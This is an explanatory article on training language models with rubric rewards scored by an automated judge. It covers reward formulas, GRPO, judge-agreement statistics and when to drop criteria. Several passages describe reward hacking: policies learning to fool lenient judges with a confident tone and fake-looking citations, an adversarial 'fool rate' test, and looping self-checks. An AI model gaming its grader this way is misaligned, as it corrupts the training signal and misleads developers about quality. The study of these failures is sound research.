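# Dropping evaluation criteria that an automated judge cannot assess

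## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning to improve a model after its initial training on text. The model, called the policy during this stage, writes responses to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known result or code that must pass tests. It is much harder for a medical question or a legal memo, where many answers are acceptable and a good one must be accurate, complete and suited to the reader.

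For tasks of this kind, developers increasingly write down their requirements and have another language model check each response against them. Each requirement is a criterion, the weighted list of criteria is a rubric, and the model that checks responses is the judge (called a verifier or grader in some papers). The reward therefore depends on how well the judge applies each criterion. When the judge applies a criterion badly, developers often delete the criterion or reword it until the judge can apply it adequately, and training then pushes the policy towards satisfying the revised rubric.

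### Where the method comes from

The older way to score open-ended responses is with a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of responses and outputs a single number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, objects that such models tend to overfit surface features like length and formatting, and that they need large volumes of human comparisons. Benchmarks had already used rubrics to test models. HealthBench, for example, grades answers in 5,000 clinical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses rubric scores to train models.

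A strong language model wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, it was given the question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and it wrote 7.5 on average. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives a weight of 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 3 to showing the arithmetic, and 2 to stating what the patient's blood values indicate.

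Under their principles for writing rubrics, a rubric should cover many sides of quality, including factual accuracy, style and safety. A person or an automated judge should also be able to assess each criterion in isolation, "without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge". These two requirements may not always be compatible, since noticing some of what makes a medical answer unsafe takes medical knowledge.

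The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings with no rubric. GPT-4o-mini both graded this test and supplied the training reward, so if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, that would have counted as improvement. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less likely to reflect such mistakes because the answers are fixed. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one short list of generic criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise, helpful), and it did worse than prompt-specific rubrics.

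### Scoring one answer

Suppose a patient describes some symptoms to a chatbot and asks what is wrong and what to take. Here is an invented rubric for that prompt, with two invented responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 3 | met | met |
| Says when to seek emergency care | 3 | met | met |
| Gives the correct dose | 2 | met | not met |
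| Contains no false claims | 4 | not met | met |
| Fits the patient's circumstances | 2 | not met | met |
| Is no longer than needed | 1 | not met | met |
| Weight earned, out of 15 | | 8 | 13 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. If the judge makes no mistakes, A's reward is 8/15 (about 0.53) and B's is 13/15 (about 0.87). That ordering seems right, because a patient with response B can ask a pharmacist for the dose, while a patient with response A cannot tell which sentence is false.

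The formula uses the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the facts, and covers only what somebody thought to write down. The result is therefore a proxy reward, a score that training raises in the hope of raising the quality it stands for. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) argues, splitting quality into explicit criteria does not change this, because the policy still learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it.

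Papers calculate the reward differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion the same weight, which would put A at 3/6 and B at 5/6 and penalize a false claim no more than a padded paragraph. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. These scores make up half of the reward, and format, citations and tool use make up the rest. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version without a formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating. That version did best in their experiments, but nobody can tell from the rating which criteria earned it.

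### From scores to a better policy

A reward of 0.53 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, therefore compares responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and the judge's verdicts determine each one's reward. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

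Suppose a group has four responses: A and B from the table, C, which meets every criterion except the ban on false claims and earns 11/15, and D, which earns 8/15. The average is 10/15 and the standard deviation is about 2.1/15. B gets an advantage of about +1.4, C gets about +0.5, and A and D get about −0.9 each. The policy becomes more likely to write responses like B and less likely to write responses like A.

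Earlier algorithms needed a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. The group average replaces that network, which saves a lot of memory, but only differences within the group now affect the update. If the judge passes all four responses on a criterion, every reward and the group average rise by the same amount, so the criterion has no effect. Each response also gets a single advantage, so GRPO reinforces everything in B, including the omission of the dose. It corrects that omission only when other responses resemble B but state the dose.

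GRPO is the most common training algorithm among the methods that Shan and Shao (2026) tabulate in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge now usually receives the prompt, the response and a single criterion, writes a short critique and then answers true or false. Each criterion gets a separate call. *MatrixReward* (2026) divides the work in a typical way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each prompt, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B acted as judge, and GRPO trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on eight responses per prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also graded the final tests, as GPT-4o-mini had done in the original work.

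Large laboratories also use this method. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons in words. The policy network is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

Zhang and colleagues tested the usual arrangement by training two small policies on medical and scientific questions and varying how the judge reported its verdicts. True-or-false verdicts often gave several responses in a group the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all identical. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties, and the resulting policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the more capable of the two judges, ratings produced the higher-scoring policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the correct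 verdicts less often than true-or-false answers did. This suggests that less accurate verdicts can be somewhat more useful for training, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence is weak.

Judging 16 responses to a prompt, the number Gunjal and colleagues used, against 7.5 criteria takes 120 verdicts. This costs little with a cheap judge. *Autorubric* (2026) puts the cost at about 12 dollars for 50 training steps on a few hundred prompts. Stronger judges cost considerably more, which Mahmoud and colleagues say is partly why weak ones remain common.

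### How far to trust the judge

Developers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, or with those of a reference panel, meaning stronger judges that take no part in training. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of verdicts on which the two sides coincide. It can flatter a judge badly. Imagine that a doctor and a judge each decide whether 100 responses meet a certain criterion:

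| | Doctor: met | Doctor: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 78 | 12 |
| Judge: not met | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 86 responses, which sounds respectable. But the doctor passes 80% of the responses and the judge 90%, so they would often agree even if each handed out verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would say "met" 72% of the time and both "not met" 2% of the time, for a chance agreement of 74%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

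$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.46$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A judge that passed every response would still agree with this doctor 80% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

The 12 responses that the judge passes and the doctor fails are false positives, and the 2 that the judge fails and the doctor passes are false negatives. The false positive rate reported in a paper depends on the denominator. Here, the 12 false positives are 12% of all verdicts but 60% of the 20 responses that really fail the criterion. The 60% figure shows how poorly this judge catches failures.

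Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of a panel of three frontier models, on criteria for medical answers, and found that agreement varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9%, and 10.3% of all its verdicts were false positives. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, and nearly all of its errors were false positives.

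Human reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement can be expected from a judge. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers and a judge apply rubrics to answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 verdicts (kappa 0.82), while the judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.69 and 0.64). The judge's most common mistake was the false positive. Santos and colleagues prefer mild leniency to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, but leniency is arguably worse than strictness in training, because each false positive rewards the policy for something the response lacks.

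A judge's measured agreement also depends on whose verdicts count as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but only 0.51 with the majority of experts. An agreement figure is therefore close to useless unless readers know what the judge was compared with.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the correct verdicts are the same, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can bring kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, one judge's kappa was 0.85 for one category of violation and about −0.01 for another that rarely occurred. Still, relying on percentage agreement alone is the more common mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges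 on choosing the better of two responses and found agreement with humans 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa on one popular benchmark. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, which probably widens the gap. On another benchmark, where every pair had one correct response, the average gap was about 10 points.

In the medical example, suppose doctors check the judge's verdicts on each criterion. The judge does well on the first three, where it only has to find a cause, a warning and a dose in the text. It is weak on the last three, which cover false claims, fit with the patient's circumstances, and length. If it misses the false claim in response A, A's score rises from 8/15 to 12/15, almost level with B. If it wrongly passes A on all three, A gets full marks and GRPO reinforces the worse answer. Those three criteria carry 7 of the 15 points, and the designers care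 about all of them. They could keep training the policy on verdicts they do not trust, or they could remove the three criteria, but removing them would also put A ahead of B.

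## What it means for a judge to be unable to assess a criterion

A criterion is judgeable for a given judge if that judge can apply it correctly from the material it receives. A stronger judge or a fuller prompt can therefore make a criterion judgeable without a change to its wording. Whether to remove a criterion that the judge applies badly depends on the cause. Four causes are common, and each calls for a different fix.

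### Why judges fail

Sometimes a judge cannot assess a criterion because it lacks the evidence. "Fits the patient's circumstances" may depend on a kidney condition that appears in the patient's medical record but not in the chat. A judge that receives only the chat cannot check this, and neither could a doctor. Supplying the evidence can make the task easy. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to Korean exam mathematics by comparing them with the correct answers it was given. On the 70,431 answers that a simple program could also grade, its verdict matched the program's 99.31% of the time. A good example also helps with writing tasks, which have no single right answer. *RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a judge and human raters preferred the same one of two texts. Giving the judge a high-quality reference text improved this agreement by 36% on end-to-end writing, while the rubric and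 the list of traits to look for added 11 to 13.5%.

The criterion "contains no false claims" is different because the judge can see the claims in the response but may not know enough medicine to tell whether they are false. A stronger judge or a reference text might fix this. Judges can also fail on criteria that need no expertise. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on single instruction-following criteria, and GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time about whether a response put things in the required order. Judges also struggled to verify format, which a short program can often do better.

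A wrong score does not prove that the judge lacks the relevant information, though. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges' scores for summaries with the predictions of probes, small predictors that take the judges' internal activations as input. On fluency, the judges' scores agreed with experts less than chance would predict, while the probes' predictions agreed with experts more than chance would predict, so the activations contained information about fluency that the scores did not reflect.

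A criterion's wording may also allow several readings. "Is no longer than needed" does not specify whose need counts. A patient who wants to know a dose and a doctor who wants every contraindication listed could correctly reach opposite verdicts. A stronger judge would not help because there is no agreed verdict for it to reach. Law examiners often face this problem. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest scores that blind human reviewers gave to the same solution were 23.9 raw points apart on average. The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but this is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy when the reviewers disagreed so much.

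Finally, a judge may err consistently in one direction. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) had experts and language models grade students' mathematics. The experts required every step in the rubric, while the judge gave generous marks to any solution with a plausible approach or a correct final answer. In two of the cases the paper describes, the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too many marks. Other judges are too strict. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded answers to legal questions, rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct but accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Different instructions might correct a consistent bias, since the judge may already be detecting what matters.

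A developer can often tell these cases apart with a few checks. If the errors on "fits the patient's circumstances" disappear once the judge receives the medical record, the evidence was missing. If two doctors apply a criterion independently and disagree, the wording is probably at fault. If the doctors agree with each other and the judge's errors nearly all go the same way, the developer can start by examining the judge's marking standard. Errors in both directions, despite good evidence and clear wording, suggest that the judge lacks skill. One criterion can have several of these problems. For example, "Is no longer than needed" is ambiguous, and judges are known to favour long responses.

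### Judges that agree and are wrong

Expert verdicts are expensive, so developers often compare automated judges with one another instead. Agreement shows that the judges apply a criterion in the same way, but they may all be making the same mistake. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models gave a Thai bar exam essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 faulted it for leaving out the decisive legal provision, which the examiner who gave it 7 thought was implicit. From the models' scores alone, the essay would have seemed easy to grade.

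Running the same judge again is even less informative. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language models for grading, are "wrong in the same places".

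In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to 42 systems. Judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so three judges from one family provide less evidence than three independent judges would. Anand also separated the noise that shrinks as a benchmark adds questions from each judge's own tendency to favour particular systems, which extra questions cannot remove when a single judge scores responses one at a time. Developers who drop criteria on which judges disagree are therefore more likely to catch ambiguous criteria than criteria that every judge gets wrong in the same way.

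### How errors enter the reward

Suppose that the policy's responses truly meet a criterion with probability $p$. The judge's true positive rate $t$ is the share of responses meeting the criterion that it passes, and its false positive rate $f$ is the share of responses failing the criterion that it also passes. The expected score on the criterion is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)p$$

A perfect judge has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the expected score is $p$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, the expected score is $0.4 + 0.5p$. An improvement in $p$ then raises the expected score half as much as it would with a perfect judge, so training still favors increasing $p$. The constant 0.4 cancels out under GRPO.

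A larger weight can make up for the half of the score difference lost to the judge's mistakes. The ban on false claims has a weight of 4 in the medical rubric, so a response without false claims should score 4 points more than one with them. With this judge, it scores only 2 points more on average. Doubling the weight to 8 restores the 4-point difference but also doubles the effect of each mistaken verdict, so training needs more responses to average out the mistakes.

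Statisticians call $t - f$ Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows what it does under GRPO when a response simply passes or fails. The gap between the average advantage of good responses and that of bad ones is

$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At $p = 0.2$, a perfect judge produces a gap of 2.5 and the judge above a gap of 1. If $t$ is smaller than $f$, the gap is negative and training makes responses worse. The formula also shows why reweighting only works in a rubric with other criteria. If this were the only one, doubling its weight would double $\sigma$ as well and change nothing.

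Judges with similar percentage agreement can differ greatly in $t - f$. The invented judge that agreed with a doctor on 86 of 100 responses has a $t$ of 78/80, or 0.975, and an $f$ of 12/20, or 0.6, so it preserves only 0.375 of the signal. The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it has a $t$ of 0.85 and an $f$ of 0.03, so it preserves 0.82 of the signal.

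*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much loss training can tolerate by randomly corrupting verdicts during training on coding tasks. With 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, the policy's best average score on unit tests was 0.892. The score was 0.869 with 30% of each, where $t - f$ is 0.4, and 0.781 with 50% of each, where the verdicts carried no information. These figures mostly come from single training runs, so small differences between settings mean little, but the overall pattern matches the formula's prediction.

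### Random error and exploitable error

In that experiment the errors were random, so the policy could not make favourable ones more likely. A real judge's errors depend on what the response looks like. Suppose that $p$ is 0.2 and the judge has the earlier rates, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$. The expected score is 0.50. The policy then learns to use a confident tone and a few citations, which make the judge overlook false claims, and $f$ rises to 0.8. The expected score is now $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.82$, although the responses contain as many false claims as before. With $f$ still at 0.4, the policy would have had to raise $p$ to 0.84 to reach the same score.

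A larger weight makes this worse, because it also multiplies the reward for fooling the judge. Since $t - f$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, real improvement now earns a fifth of what it did. Random error is therefore a reason to reweight a criterion or collect more verdicts, while exploitable error is a reason to remove the criterion or find a better judge. Removing it stops the false gain, but the reward then no longer discourages false claims.

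The policy can exploit false negatives much less than false positives. It can learn to make good responses easier for the judge to recognise, but this only helps responses that meet the criterion. In the example, perfect recognition would add $p(1-t) = 0.02$ to the original score, while fooling the judge on every bad response would add $(1-p)(1-f) = 0.48$. Leniency is most dangerous when the policy rarely meets the criterion, as is often the case at the start of training.

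Error rates that developers measure before training may not hold during it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by letting a judge's true and false positive rates differ between kinds of output in its statistical method. A judge's reliability can also depend on who wrote the response. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test of whether it could replace a human reviewer when people had written the solutions, but failed when language models had written them. There were too few reviewers to be sure of the difference. Still, a developer who validates a judge on human answers and then uses it to train a model assumes that no such difference exists.

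A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge makes no factual mistake. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), rubric scores rewarded visible self-checking, and the policy then went into loops of rewriting and rechecking in 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition problems.

### What experts and judges made of the same criteria

The most detailed comparison of judges and experts on individual criteria comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans for machine-learning research. Twenty-five experts compared its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. Three frontier models made the same comparisons.

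The judges matched the experts' majority verdict 78 to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, a fairly objective criterion, and 50 to 66% of the time on which plan was clearer to execute, a more subjective one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives much weaker support than these percentages for concluding that judges can handle objective criteria but not subjective ones. GPT-5-Thinking had a kappa of about 0.33 on both criteria. Claude-4-Sonnet matched the experts 78% of the time on requirements, but its kappa was −0.085, slightly worse than chance.

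The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77.1% of comparisons on requirements, but in only 43.7% on clarity. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would often have agreed with the experts on requirements without reading either plan. Some of the gap in agreement between the two criteria therefore reflects how one-sided the experts' verdicts were.

Both groups also decided whether each plan satisfied the individual items of its rubric. The judges agreed with the experts on only 22 to 49% of the items the experts marked as satisfied, but on 89 to 98% of those they marked as violated. If we take the experts as correct, $t$ is between 0.22 and 0.49, $f$ is between 0.02 and 0.11, and $t - f$ is between about 0.2 and 0.4. These strict judges lose about as much of the signal as the lenient one in the medical example.

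Goel and colleagues think that the experts and the judges treated partial fulfilment differently. The experts generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges were told to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven guidelines, such as giving specific details and overlooking no flaws. If that is right, ambiguity about what "satisfied" means shows up in the numbers as a consistent bias. The judges did share an interpretation, agreeing more with each other on rubric items (kappa of 0.37 to 0.42, measured over a larger set of plans) than with the experts (0.10 to 0.25).

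### Grading work that the judge could not produce

The same project tested whether a model can judge work that is better than its own. The judge during training was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, but unlike the policy it could see the rubric and a reference solution drawn from a published paper. Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, so the copy must have been able to recognise better plans than it could write. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, also improved when trained with a copy of itself as judge, going from satisfying 12.0% of rubric items to 21.7%, as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet. It reached 20.0% without the reference solution, which suggests that most of the gain came from the rubric.

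After about 120 training steps, however, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude-4-Sonnet's stopped rising with them, and the plans began to fill up with unnecessary detail. The divergence was worse on some criteria, such as efficiency in cost and effort, where the training judge's scores rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell. The experts seem to have agreed with Claude-4-Sonnet. They considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons, even though Goel and colleagues had chosen a version from step 100, before the overall scores diverged. A judge can therefore improve a policy overall while making it worse on one criterion.

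### Auditing a rubric for more than agreement

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) audited rubrics from six sources for four properties. One source was the paper's own method, which derives criteria from people's choices between pairs of responses. These rubrics apply to many prompts, unlike the prompt-specific ones in the medical example.

The structural checks test whether a criterion measures one behaviour, does not contradict itself, has a clear scope, is concrete enough to score, and is observable. The paper defines observability in two ways. In the main text, a judge may use the prompt, the response and any context that the developer supplies. In the appendix, it may use only the prompt and the response, without outside knowledge or a correct answer. For example, "Gives the correct dose" could pass under the broader definition if the judge receives a dosing table,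 but would fail under the narrower one.

The audit measures reliability by how much three judges agree and how stable a judge's scores are when it repeats the scoring or sees the criterion paraphrased. Its measures of preference fit include how often a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred. To test the last property, resistance to gaming, one model writes 500 responses for each criterion that are meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and another model checks whether those scoring at least 7 are in fact violations. The fool rate is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 and are confirmed as violations.

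No source ranked first on every measure. The table shows two earlier methods, AgentEval and Auto-Rubric, and three versions of the Amazon rubric. The agreement values are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can also handle several judges and graded scores.

| Rubric | Structural checks passed, out of 5 | Agreement among judges | Fool rate | Picks the preferred response |
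|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selecting criteria | 3.83 | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, after rewording criteria | 4.39 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

Agreement was a poor guide to how easily responses could fool the judge. On one dataset, two rubrics had almost the same agreement, 0.811 and 0.805, but fool rates of 29.5% and 68.7%. A low fool rate may only mean that the criteria rarely apply. Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that, in one dataset, they applied to about 3% of prompts on average, which left the attacker little to exploit. Specific criteria can be easier to game than vague ones. For example, the Amazon rubric requires claims to be based on evidence, and an attacker can target this requirement with text that looks like a citation but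 has no real support.

One of the two repairs that Roy and colleagues tried keeps a criterion only if the response that people preferred usually scores higher on it. A length criterion, for instance, would be dropped if the preferred response were longer only half the time, even if it separated many pairs of responses. This raised the rubric's accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but a judge that gave an overall verdict without a rubric did about as well. With Kimi K2.5 as the judge, the filtered rubric reached 70.5% when the model scored each criterion before its verdict, the same as rubric-free judgement. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, rubric-free judgement was ahead, 68.7% to 67.0%. Selecting criteria this way seems mainly to have undone the harm caused by the original rubric. It is also risky for requirements that people tend to overlook when they choose between responses,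 and Roy and colleagues exclude safety rules from its intended use.

The other repair rewords criteria. A model receives examples of the judge's mistakes on a criterion and proposes edits of seven kinds. An edit can restrict the criterion to relevant prompts, list features that deserve no credit, cap the score for a serious flaw, split a compound criterion, replace an abstract quality with observable behaviour, warn the judge about a known trick, or make a core requirement a precondition for a high score. The procedure accepts an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate examples without reducing reliability by more than a set limit. Under the strict version of that limit, the average fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

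Since the judge stayed the same, at least some of its exploitable errors must have come from the wording. The exact rates are uncertain because the model that checks for violations also makes mistakes. In a sample of 42 responses that three people also labelled, it flagged 22 as violations, and 16 of those flags were correct. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics, and a policy in training might find tricks that their attacker missed.

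Rewording also cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks. One of the example edits caps a response's score if it contains a verifiably false claim. In the medical rubric, such a cap would keep a correct dose from offsetting response A's false claim, but only if the judge detected that the claim was false.

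## How criteria are dropped from a rubric

A developer who does not trust a judge to assess false claims, fit with the patient's circumstances, or length can stop scoring all three. These then count as dropped criteria because the reward no longer includes them, even though the designers still care about them. Coverage is the share of the full rubric, by weight, that the reward still includes. A criterion that is left out at random for one training step and then restored does not count as dropped.

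Some developers delete criteria on which judges disagree, or score only as many as their resources allow. Others test each criterion with a judge before adding it to the rubric. Still others start from tasks whose requirements a program can verify, and so leave out requirements that are harder to verify. Most of the published examples are benchmarks, which rank finished models, but the same filters can produce a rubric for training.

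### Reasons for dropping criteria

Criteria are most often dropped because the judge's verdicts on them are noisy. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Surge AI, warns that reinforcement learning efficiently finds and exploits noise in a reward.

Cost also matters. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), calls to the judge take up most of each training step's running time. The method uses a strong model once to write the rubrics and a cheaper judge for the repeated scoring. Having people assess the difficult criteria would cost far more. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work on one task, which cost about $86.

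The third reason is gaming, and the evidence for it is strong. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes agents trained to operate desktop applications. A judge's verdict on each attempt served as the reward, and a rule-based check also graded the attempt. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate under CUAJudge rose 25 points more than the pass rate under the rule-based check. With the paper's own judge, the difference was only 4.2 points, so in this case a better judge removed most of the problem without any criterion having to be dropped.

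DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. In mathematics, rules checked the final answer and the format instead. This prevents policies from exploiting a judge model's errors, but the reward does not measure whether the reasoning behind the answer was sound.

### Filters that require agreement

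The strictest filter keeps a criterion only if several judges give identical verdicts on every response. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it in *FinResearchBench II* to build a benchmark for financial research reports. They collected reports from ten systems on each of 104 user questions, and language models wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then applied each criterion to all ten reports on its question. They agreed on all ten reports for only 3,687 criteria (25.5%). A second filter removed criteria that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, since these cannot separate the systems. That left 2,600 criteria, or 18% of the original set.

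Luan and colleagues say they prefer a small set of reproducible criteria to a larger, noisier one. They also checked the judges against three financial analysts on 4,052 criterion-report pairs. When each group was unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time, which is good evidence for trusting the criteria that the filter keeps. But the judges disagreed among themselves on 616 pairs, and the analysts were unanimous on 245 of those (about 40%), so the filter would also remove requirements that were clear enough for three experts to agree on.

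For *Prosa*, a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) deleted a criterion if all 16 tested models passed it, all 16 failed it, its verdict changed when a judge graded the same response three times, or the two best models failed it while the worst passed. This removed 4,512 of 12,920 criteria (34.9%) and left 19 of the 1,000 conversations with none, so they dropped those conversations too. Three judges then ranked all 16 models in the same order, whereas they had agreed on at least 14 of the 16 places before the filtering.

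These rules make sense for ranking models, but some of them would be risky for a reward. Developers may most want to teach a requirement that every current model fails, although a policy trained with GRPO cannot learn it until some responses meet it. A requirement that every model meets may need to stay in the reward so that the policy keeps meeting it. Deleting criteria that the best models fail also assumes that the rest of the rubric has ranked those models correctly. In the medical example, the better response omits the dose and the worse one gives it, and under this rule that sort of pattern is a reason to delete the criterion.

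### A softer threshold: CalibratedRubric

Unanimity on every response removes a criterion for one slip by one judge. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, replace it with a score. They assume that the judges all agree about a given criterion with some unknown probability $q$, and they begin by treating every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(1, 1). Each response then counts as one trial, in which the judges either all agree or do not. After $n_{\text{total}}$ responses, with full agreement on $n_{\text{agree}}$ of them, the best estimate of $q$ is

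$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

The extra 1 and 2 act as one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, which keeps a short run of agreement from looking like certainty. At their strictest setting, Chen and colleagues keep a criterion if $\hat{q}$ is at least 0.80. With ten responses, the judges must agree on at least nine (10/12, or 0.83), because eight gives only 0.75. Agreement on two responses out of two also gives 0.75, so the criterion is dropped.

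The calculation needs no human labels, but it needs at least three judges, because with two, unanimity is the same as pairwise agreement and adds no information. For criteria that pass, the majority verdict counts.

| Criteria | Labels used for comparison | Criteria kept | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decision support | Language models | 286 of 624 | 0.851 | 0.971 |
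| Financial evidence reasoning | Language models | 81 of 195 | 0.883 | 0.973 |
| JudgmentBench (legal work) | People | Not reported | 0.604 | 0.743 |

The JudgmentBench result is the most informative because it compares the judges with people. The two financial sets lost more than half of their criteria, and their comparison labels came from language models. Keeping only the criteria on which language models agree should almost automatically raise agreement with other language-model labels.

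Even on JudgmentBench, the filter did not change the judges' verdicts, only which criteria counted. A criterion's score was also a weak predictor of the judges' agreement with the human labels, with a correlation of 0.127 compared with 0.56 to 0.59 in the financial sets. The judges marked criteria as met 56 to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering does not fully remove this leniency. They trained no policy, so the study does not show what a model would learn from the remaining criteria.

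Chen and colleagues also compared their selection method with a more drastic "hard" filter, which keeps criteria only if they separate the systems under test. On one set of responses from six systems, the hard filter kept four criteria for creative tasks and none for high-risk tasks, where a violation has especially serious consequences. They report this as a weakness of the hard filter, and the agreement score did not cause it.

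### Why filters remove some criteria more than others

Chen and colleagues also derive how many criteria unanimity should remove. Suppose that $K$ judges each make mistakes on a criterion at rate $e$, independently of one another. They all agree on a response if they are all right or all wrong. The probability that they agree on one response from each of $M$ systems is therefore

$$\left[(1-e)^K + e^K\right]^M$$

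With 3 judges and 5 systems, about 46% of criteria remain when the error rate is 5%, and about 9% when it is 15%. The table also gives results for ten systems, and for the softer threshold under the same assumptions.

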